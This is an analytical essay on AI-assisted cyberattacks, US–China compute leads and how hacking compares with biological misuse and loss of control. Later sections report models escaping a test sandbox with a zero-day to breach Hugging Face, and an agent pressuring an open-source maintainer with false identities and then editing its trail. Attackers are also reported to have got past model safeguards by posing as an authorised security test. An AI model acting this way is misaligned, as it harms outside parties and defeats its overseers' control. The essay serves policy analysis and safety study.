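In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that it is hard for a government to coerce a rival by threatening to hack it. If the government proves that it can shut down the rival's power grid, for example, the rival learns what to repair, but if it reveals nothing, the rival has little reason to believe the threat. Gartzke also argued that the damage from hacking is usually temporary, so it changes the balance of power only if armed forces take advantage before the rival repairs it.

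The problem with threats is partly due to scarce labour. When a skilled team needed months to find a way into a grid, revealing it to back up a threat wasted months of work. An attacker whose AI can find another within a week loses little by revealing one. However many hackers a country has, it still needs armed forces to exploit the disruption they cause. In a war over Taiwan, China has forces nearby that could exploit even a short outage, so it might want only a few days of confusion in American ports and airfields.

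Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) examines the best-known attack on industrial machinery. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. It probably broke about 1,000 of them, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Lindsay argued that only a strong state could carry out such a precise attack, because it took years of work, close knowledge of the plant and equipment to test on, and that it delayed Iran only modestly.

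AI could now do much of the programming for an attack like Stuxnet, which used several zero-days, because models have become good at finding flaws and writing exploits. But Stuxnet's attackers also had to know how the plant was set up, get their code onto machines that weren't connected to the internet, and test it on real centrifuges, which a model can't obtain through more reasoning. Models have completed a simulated attack on industrial controls, but the designers of such a simulation make sure it has a path that works, and a real plant may not have one.

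Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, because they work inside systems that somebody else built and can take back. Learning an unfamiliar system takes time. Hackers who hurry make mistakes, and large effects are harder to hide or contain. His main evidence comes from Russian attacks on Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers for up to six hours. In 2017 the Russian program NotPetya spread much faster and did much more damage, but it also hit companies around the world, including Russian ones.

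AI should help attackers most with speed, since mapping a network and preparing an attack are mainly labour. It helps less with control, because an attacker can't be sure how somebody else's system will react, and AI agents may do things nobody asked for. Using more agents can also make the attack easier to notice.

### Espionage and access planted before a war

Most of these objections don't apply to espionage, because a spy doesn't need to frighten anyone or break anything. The Independent's *Asian cyber-spy group breached 37 foreign governments* (2026) describes one group that compromised about 37 governments within a year. Its victims included one country's parliament and several national police organisations.

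Chinese hackers have had similar success in the United States. One group, Salt Typhoon, got so far into American telephone networks that two years later the United States can't say with confidence that the group is gone, according to CSIS. The group could pick out individuals in the data it reached, including Donald Trump and JD Vance when they were candidates. Chinese hackers have also compromised the Treasury, the National Guard and the systems police use for wiretaps.

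CSIS thinks this ability to pick out individuals suggests that Salt Typhoon combined what it collected with large language models. If so, AI may be removing an old limit on espionage, the need for people to read what spies steal. Reading it with AI could take far more compute than the break-in. A terabyte of plain text is about 250 billion tokens. At the LessWrong commenter's rate of 0.19 chip-hours per million tokens, a thousand Blackwell chips could read it in about two days. A petabyte, a thousand times as much, would take them more than five years. Spies would first narrow the data down with smaller models and keyword searches, so the real figures would be much lower. Still, a shortage of inference compute would probably restrict the bulk reading of stolen data more than it would restrict the theft.

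In *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report of September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi are more worried about sabotage. They write that China has planted malicious software and kept dormant access in American water systems, energy grids, telecommunications and transport. They think China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to "wreak havoc" in a conflict. CSIS adds that a second group, the Chinese military's Volt Typhoon, got into American military installations overseas.

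Planting access in advance avoids some of the problems scholars describe. Hackers can take years to learn a system, so they don't have to give up control for speed. An outage at the start of a war also doesn't need to last long. Planted access may even help with threats. CSIS says the United States and its allies don't know with confidence which of their systems China could attack. Beijing can therefore benefit from the fear of an attack without revealing where its access is. But in a crisis, it still couldn't be sure the access would work, and American leaders might respond to a blackout by fighting harder.

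These intrusions are strong evidence that Chinese hacking is dangerous, but weaker evidence that the danger depends on AI compute. China gained much of this access before AI models could hack well. It also has less need than most attackers to replace people with AI, since its talent pipeline numbers in the hundreds of thousands, according to CSIS. AI could still help China map more networks and regain access when an update closes the old way in.

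Ferren and colleagues consider the American lead in AI useful, though the United States is ahead "only by months". They want more secure products, a larger federal cyber workforce, operations against Chinese hackers' infrastructure and better information about their campaigns. They also mention export controls, alongside sanctions, as a penalty for continued Chinese aggression. A government can threaten to tighten export controls only if it has not already imposed the strictest ones.

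### Attacks that used AI

In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, an early demonstration of how much labour AI can save. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The company wrote that the campaign relied on features that had barely existed a year earlier, such as models' ability to act as agents that run in loops. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its claims. The hackers used what Just Security calls relatively unsophisticated tools, and only a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

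A group using an AI agent broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The security company Trend Micro reports that the agent helped at every stage, from getting in to moving through the networks. In some cases, the group stole the data it was after. Breaking into six government bodies in nine days would be a lot of work for a small team, though there is no count of failed attempts.

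The fullest account of an autonomous attack comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that sells to governments. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how Dream recovered 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace. Up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves over about four days. They looked up published research on the systems they were attacking, scored possible routes by their chance of success, and changed tactics when blocked. Other agents rechecked their findings. In total, the agents compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

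The Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan, whose digital ministry confirmed in August that hackers abroad had attacked its agencies with AI agents the month before. But the ministry described the attack as a mixture of manual work and AI assistance, and said the agencies had dealt with it, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) says the attackers expanded the operation to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, while Blanchard and Satter say only that they scanned the nuclear agency for flaws. The files contained simplified Chinese, but Dream did not link the attack to a state or a known group.

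The agents didn't need zero-days. Lagonsin lists passwords predictable from employee numbers, a user database with no login, and a system that accepted unsigned credentials. The attackers built the operation from public AI models and open-source software, and got past the models' safeguards by describing the operation as an authorised security test. If one AI hacker needs roughly one Blackwell chip, eight agents would need about eight. No plausible export control would keep eight chips from a determined attacker, but better passwords would have closed one of the ways in.

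Other operations did worse. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who used a DeepSeek model to scan more than 460 targets and broke into at least three. The known break-ins are less than 1 percent of the targets, but that may be enough for a criminal using a cheap model. The AI then made a mistake that exposed its working files. The criminal gained speed but lost control, which looks like Maschmeyer's trade-off.

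Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including some in which AI systems escaped containment rather than attacking on someone's orders. Tenable sells security software, so it has a reason to overstate the threat, but seven is a small count. The known case closest to what people feared from Mythos caused no damage. Virtual Uncle, a technology blog, says Google reported that a criminal group had used AI tools to find a zero-day, built an exploit and prepared to use it widely, but that Google caught the preparations first.

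Outsiders learned about several of these attacks because the attackers were careless or used someone else's service. Anthropic could see its own users' activity. In the Mexican case conversations leaked, Dream recovered a workspace, and the DeepSeek user's files were exposed. A careful group running an open-weight model on its own machines would leave much less to find. The known cases therefore probably make attackers who use AI look clumsier than they are.

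### The Binance theft

The most expensive hack of 2026 may have had little to do with AI. On 29 October, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, which had also stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025 (Condon (2026), in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*). North Korea denied the accusation.

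*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the company's own report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, with an offer from a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that infected his computer.

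On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. The script took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets within four minutes, and the attackers then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

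Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was that the victim's own AI tool helped the attackers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, gives AI a larger role, saying that it makes hacking "so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this quote as blaming AI for the theft, but his words are about hacking in general, and it is easier for Binance to blame a new technology than its own security.

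Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, takes a position between them. He finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks its speed and the quick spread of the money across thousands of wallets suggest that AI helped. An ordinary script can also act within minutes, so speed is weak evidence. Segal's explanation fits the known facts better, since the same group had stolen $1.5 billion in early 2025, when AI was much worse at hacking.

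A thief who steals cryptocurrency has money almost immediately, whereas someone who takes over a water plant has to negotiate a ransom and someone who steals personnel records has to find a buyer. These extra steps limit how much crime will grow when break-ins become easier. A US compute lead over China would do little to prevent the cryptocurrency theft, because the suspects in this case are North Korean and spent months deceiving two engineers. A lead might help indirectly if it delayed the Chinese open-weight models that such groups can download.

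### Flaws, exploits and losses

In the same month as the Binance theft, researchers using OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in PHP, soon known as PHP2Shell. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their websites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. Here AI helped the people repairing the software, and much of the early disruption came from precautions.

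Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. Writing exploits used to require scarce experts, so AI could raise that share even if nobody found another flaw. But attackers also ignored most flaws because they already had easier ways in, and making exploits easier to write doesn't change that. Google's threat researchers counted only 75 zero-days used in real attacks in 2024, even though Chinese espionage and ordinary crime were both thriving.

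Figures for financial losses are even harder to use. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, much of it from fraud. The Binance theft equals more than a third of that, so one patient group can raise a year's losses enough to look like a trend. Zhao told the Oxford Union that the cryptocurrency industry suffers three or four hacks a day (Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Without a comparable count from before AI could hack, that number can't show whether AI has made hacks more frequent.

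### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and did so within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

Warner brought up the test while arguing that developers should have to test their most advanced models before release. None of the witnesses was in a position to confirm his account. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade group and three policy organisations, for a hearing about innovation and affordability.

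An anonymous US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies ran the tests together. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

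The Economist's Shashank Joshi, whose article spread Warner's words widely, also warned against taking them literally. He thought the result must have depended on "using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out that caveat. Some readers had concluded that an AI hacked the NSA from outside. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that this was an internal exercise in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks.

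The official's version seems more likely, because the official was describing the test, while the senator was repeating a general's summary. It is still worrying, because these should be some of the best-defended systems in the country, and a spy who is already inside one, or has bribed someone who is, could use the same flaws. But the government hasn't said how serious the flaws were or whether an older model would have found them. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, who wanted Washington to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at such work but "not uniquely good".

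If the agencies repaired what they found, this was a good use of a lead, because they could search their own networks some months before a Chinese company released a model of roughly the same class. The same model could presumably find flaws in Chinese networks, and nobody outside the government would hear about it if it did. Public incidents therefore leave out much of how a lead might help American spies and what harm losing it might do.

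### Why breaking codes is different

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to new findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the findings are, but the value of a lead in code-breaking depends on different factors from the value of a lead in finding ordinary bugs.

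An ordinary bug affects one program, and users are safe from it once they install a fix. But a weakness in a widely used encryption method can affect thousands of programs, all of which have to switch to a new method. This can take much longer than a lead of six or 12 months. The United States has been planning for years to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break, and its target date is 2035.

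Replacing the method also doesn't protect old messages. A spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it whenever a method becomes available, without breaking into anything or leaving a trace. Suppose American researchers discover a weakness now and China discovers it L months later. A recorded message is safe only if it no longer needs to be secret by then:

months until the message is sent + months it must stay secret < L

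Extending L from six months to 12 therefore protects messages that must stay secret for between six and 12 months, such as the plan for an exercise in nine months. The route of next week's naval patrol doesn't need the extra time. The name of an agent or the design of a warhead must stay secret for decades, so no realistic compute lead would be long enough to protect it. The only remedy is to stop sending such secrets with the weak method as soon as possible.

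Digital signatures prove, for example, that a software update really comes from Microsoft. An attacker who can forge them gains little from recordings of old traffic, and the forgeries work only on computers that still accept the old kind of signature. A lead therefore works here as it does for ordinary bugs, and a country that finished replacing the old signatures before its rival found the weakness would be safe.

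A lead in code-breaking can also last much longer than a lead in AI models. By 1974, IBM's researchers knew a powerful method for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed an American encryption standard to resist it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Academic researchers published it only around 1990. A code-breaking method can stay secret that long because using it doesn't reveal it, whereas an exploit runs on the victim's machine, where somebody may find it.

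But such a lead can also be lost quickly. The main idea behind a new attack might fit on a few pages, and a spy who stole them would not need the model that found the attack or the chips that trained the model. A hurried change of encryption method would also give China a hint, much as a software fix points attackers to the flaw. And if Chinese labs reach the same general ability six months later, their models may find the weakness on their own. Compute could help a country find such weaknesses first, but keeping them secret depends on guarding a small number of people and documents.

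### How far a quiet record can reassure

Since Mythos appeared, known AI-assisted attacks have caused much less damage than the worst warnings suggested. The record of known attacks is fairly good evidence about theft and destruction, because victims notice both. Binance, for example, would almost certainly have noticed a missing $6.3 billion. If open-weight models let ordinary criminals empty banks at will, some banks would probably have been emptied by now.

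Espionage can take far longer to come to light. Russian spies put malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds in the spring of 2020, and nobody discovered it until December. Suppose, for illustration, that spies break in at a steady rate, and that each break-in has the same chance of discovery every month and stays hidden for 12 months on average. The share of break-ins from the last t months that defenders have found so far is

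1 − (12/t)(1 − e^(−t/12))

That comes to about 27 percent for the eight months since the Mythos announcement, and about 12 percent for the roughly three months since Zhipu released GLM-5.3. So even if spies had used GLM-5.3 heavily from the start, most of what they did would still be unknown in early December.

Repairs also make the record harder to interpret, as they did with Lambert's argument about the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3. Attackers need time to learn new tools, and the Binance thieves took five months even with mostly old tools.

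The record of past hacking is least informative about war. Chinese hackers may have had access to American water systems for years without stopping a pump, because Beijing has had no reason to use that access. Better AI could double the number of systems they can reach without causing any visible harm. That number would matter only if China attacked, and how quickly each plant could restart its pumps would then matter at least as much.

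## How hacking ranks against biological misuse and loss of control

Victims of known AI-assisted cyberattacks have mostly lost money and data. Two other dangers from AI could kill far more people. One is biological misuse, in which someone uses AI to make and release a dangerous germ. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

Someone who thinks people overstate hacking compared with these dangers could mean any of four things:

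- Hacking would kill fewer people.
- A disaster is less likely to come from hacking.
- Victims can recover from hacking more easily.
- Policy can do less about hacking.

A smaller danger can still be a better reason for a policy if the policy prevents much more of it. Suppose biological misuse causes ten times as much expected harm as hacking, but a longer compute lead would prevent 10 percent of the harm from hacking and only 0.5 percent of the harm from biological misuse. The lead would then prevent twice as much harm from hacking as from biological misuse.

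### Deaths, likelihood and recovery

Hacking ranks below biological misuse and loss of control when the three are measured by deaths. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published a few months before Mythos Preview, Amodei argues that a biological attack could kill millions of people and that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill anyone. The possible death toll from loss of control has no obvious upper limit. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI misbehaving on its own could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity. A cyberattack can still kill indirectly, for example if a hospital loses its systems or a city loses power in winter.

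Hacking ranks first in likelihood. Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computers, and Amodei notes that the same isn't true of biological attacks. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple someone's chance of success in several areas relevant to such attacks, but the chance without AI is unknown and probably small. The best objection Amodei knows to the biological concern is that few people who want to start an epidemic have the patience for months of work, even with AI guidance.

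Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He worries about what millions of people might do over several years. If a billion people had a model that could help, one in 100 million tried each year, and one attempt in 100 worked, there would be ten attempts a year and a successful attack about once a decade. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The likelihood of losing control of an AI is the hardest of the three to judge. Models have already attacked computers that nobody told them to attack, but Amodei rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, or even that things will go wrong by default.

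Recovery is usually easier after hacking than after biological misuse or loss of control. Ukraine had its power back within hours of the 2015 attack on its grid, and within a week of the Binance theft, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted almost half of the stolen money. Stolen secrets are an exception, because nobody can take back a copy. A contagious germ spreads by itself while governments are still organising tests and vaccines. An AI that had copied itself onto many machines outside its operators' reach might be just as hard to remove.

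The three risks also call for different policies. Defenders can repair software, and Amodei hopes that with enough investment they could keep up with attackers. He expects less from biological defences, so he wants AI companies to block dangerous answers and the law to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. AI companies can guard against loss of control by testing their models, monitoring them and keeping them off the internet. Most of these measures would work about as well with a short US lead over China as with a long one.

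### How AI companies rank the three dangers

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its safety framework, the document in which a company sets out what it will do if its models become dangerous. The Forum's summary lists these hacking thresholds for the three leading American developers:

| Company | What a model must be able to do to reach the threshold |
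|---|---|
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days |
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Build zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |

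A company that sets a threshold for a danger takes it seriously, but doesn't necessarily rank it above other dangers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement without ranking them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, lists hacking alongside weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In June, Amodei likewise proposed that outside testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others.

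On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, its top level of hacking danger, for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given that rating for hacking. Two days later it released the model widely, with stronger protections against harmful use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release suggests that OpenAI thinks safeguards can manage even this level of danger, though it also had commercial reasons to release the model.

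OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thinks its framework, mostly written in 2023, fits the systems it is building.

Anthropic seems to worry more about biological misuse and loss of control than about hacking. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but no new one for hacking. More than a third of the report's 186 pages deal with misaligned models (those whose aims differ from what their developers intended) in high-stakes settings.

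Amodei gives the clearest ranking. Among the ways individuals or small groups could use AI to cause destruction, he puts biology first "by far" and gives hacking a single paragraph. He worries more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list. He argues for chip controls mainly as a defence against dictatorship, and calls them perhaps the most important single action available.

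Mythos changed when he expected the risks to arrive more than how serious he thought each one was. In June he wrote that biological risks might follow hacking. He meant the order in which they would arrive, which is consistent with his earlier view that biology is the more serious danger.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that the thresholds mostly concern help for attackers with little skill, and that the frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these could do the most harm. The main purpose of a compute lead is to restrain one such group, the Chinese state's hackers. A company's ranking of hacking could therefore be correct for its own product decisions but of little use for US chip policy.

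### Whether hacking gets too much attention

Most damage from hacking is financial, and victims can reverse much of it. Defenders also have the same tools as attackers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

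Hacking may also attract attention because researchers can test it easily. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. A severe danger could therefore go untracked if nobody can measure it well. From January to October 2026, AISI published at least seven blog posts on how well models hack, but only two under chemistry and biology. Those counts probably exaggerate the difference in attention, because responsible researchers don't publish everything they learn about making pathogens.

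People who rank hacking first can answer that it is the danger already happening. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme in October to protect power grids, water and transport, it wrote that state-backed hackers had spent years gaining footholds in such systems to disrupt them, and that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He told reporters that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics within a week.

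Hacking's low ranking by deaths is also less certain than it looks. A wartime attack that disabled many hospitals and power stations at once could kill far more people than any hack so far. Amodei himself worries that AI could attack the satellites that detect nuclear launches, which could weaken nuclear deterrence.

The complaint about attention is most convincing where a neglected measure would cost little. For example, the United States had no federal requirement to screen DNA orders when Amodei wrote. A few more months of lead over China wouldn't replace a screening law, and Congress could pass one without taking anything away from software repair.

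### Hacking as a way out of human control

Hacking and loss of control overlap, although ranking them treats them as separate dangers. Hacking skill could help an AI system escape its operators by breaking through the barriers around it, taking over other computers to run on and hiding what it was doing, though the skill doesn't give the system a reason to disobey.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke through such barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says they used a zero-day to leave an isolated test environment and then got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told them to target the company. A model with the same tendency but less hacking skill might have stayed inside the test environment.

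Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. In these cases the models didn't have to defeat a barrier, because somebody had set up the test environment wrongly.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the case that looks most like deliberate deception. In late July the institute compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards to measure their full ability. In ten runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

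In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its network and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found that no harm had resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

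Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, though the true rate under these conditions is uncertain. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and public instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, the institute had also worded the task wrongly, which led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the test. Other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

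AISI's early analysis was mixed, and it couldn't be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its lies are weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person, though an agent that mistakes the real world for a test can do just as much damage.

The agents in these incidents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, not to seize power or even to keep themselves running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's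 *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

It isn't clear that more capable models have fewer of these faults. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Progress in hacking raises the risk of losing control even if models become no more willing to act without authorisation, because better hacking ability makes such models more dangerous.

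Hacking could also enable biological misuse, because a single successful hack of an AI company could give a thief a strong model with no biological safeguards. Anthropic runs a separate program that checks its models' answers and blocks dangerous ones to stop people from getting help with weapons. Someone who stole a model's parameters could run the model without that program and train away the model's own refusals.

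Work against hacking is useful even to someone who cares only about the larger dangers of biological misuse and loss of control. Fixing software vulnerabilities gives a runaway AI fewer ways to spread, and better security at AI companies protects their safeguards against biological misuse. Neither benefit requires a US lead over China, though a lead would give defenders more time.

### Which danger a compute lead reduces most

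A compute lead works best against an attacker who needs a lot of compute and can't get it elsewhere. The Chinese state comes closest to this when it searches for new flaws across many programs or reads stolen data in bulk. Criminals don't fit the description well, since about eight chips were probably enough to run the agents that attacked Taiwan's government. A lead can affect criminals mainly by delaying the Chinese open-weight models they download.

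Biological misuse depends even less on large amounts of compute. Someone seeking help with a pathogen would need a capable model to answer questions over weeks or months, which might use a small fraction of one chip's capacity. Halving China's compute would still leave more than enough for this.

Delay also matters for biological misuse, because Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind leading American models on biological tasks, and that it refused none of the sensitive tasks it was given. Anthropic points out that as of 2025 none of China's 13 top labs had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. If chip controls delayed the next such model by three months, they would delay the danger by the same amount, unless someone outside China published an equally capable model first.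 In three months, defenders could start screening more DNA orders, but they could hardly prepare vaccines for unknown germs.

Biology is also where cooperation with China looks most plausible. Amodei is sceptical about most international agreements on AI but sees some chance of one here, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." Many countries have already joined a treaty against developing biological weapons. China gains from spying on the United States, whereas an epidemic started by a terrorist would threaten both countries. Anthropic thinks talks on AI safety would go best if the United States had a large lead. But the harshest chip controls could slow progress on biological misuse, where China's help would be most useful, if they made Beijing less willing to talk.

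A US lead could either raise or lower the risk of loss of control. The most capable models usually appear first in the leading country, and the models in the July incidents were all American. A lead over China would not contain an American model that breaks out of a test. The lead might help indirectly by giving American companies time to make their models safer, or by delaying equally capable Chinese models whose developers take fewer precautions.

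A compute lead therefore addresses hacking by the Chinese state more directly than it addresses biological misuse or loss of control. The benefit may still be small, because a few thousand AI hackers need only a few thousand chips. Someone could, without contradiction, rank biological misuse as the worst danger and still think hacking is the better reason to restrict chips.

### Whether racing for a lead makes control harder to keep

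Precautions take compute and time, and a lead can help provide both. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach checks everything a model writes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that it uses about 20 percent extra compute. If every American lab lost that much useful compute, and effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the American lead would shrink by just under a month (12 × ln 1.2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.9).

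Delays would shrink the lead more than monitoring would. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. If all American labs waited six weeks and also did the monitoring, the lead would shrink by about 2.3 months. The United States would stay ahead if it started with a six-month lead, but not with a two-month lead.

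Companies don't necessarily use a lead to improve safety, however. American models were already several months ahead of Chinese ones in July, yet OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the models could do. A longer lead over China wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

American companies also race each other. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, for example, appeared at around the same time. A company that fears losing customers to a rival a few weeks behind will feel much the same pressure whether Chinese labs are six months behind or 18. This weakens the argument that a long national lead would let companies relax.

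The United States could lengthen its lead over China by refusing to sell it chips, which slows China without requiring any American company to move faster. It could also build more data centres and train larger models sooner, but that brings forward the day when American models become hard to control. Someone who fears losing control should therefore much prefer refusing to sell chips.

Refusing chips also has a downside for safety. A Chinese lab short of compute would find it harder to spare an extra 20 percent for monitoring, especially if it was trying to catch up. Having fewer chips would probably make its models less capable, but the lab might also monitor them less closely. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

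Amodei's position shows how fear of losing a lead can discourage caution. Early in 2026 he wrote that slowing AI substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. By September he was asking companies to slow down, while still calling for strict controls on chips for China. Politicians who had justified the lead by the danger of Chinese hacking would find it hard to accept a slowdown that used more time than the controls gained.

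A government could make companies use part of the lead for safety work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A legal requirement would apply to all American labs at once, so none would fall behind another by obeying it. It wouldn't apply to Chinese labs, so any delay it caused would shrink the US lead.
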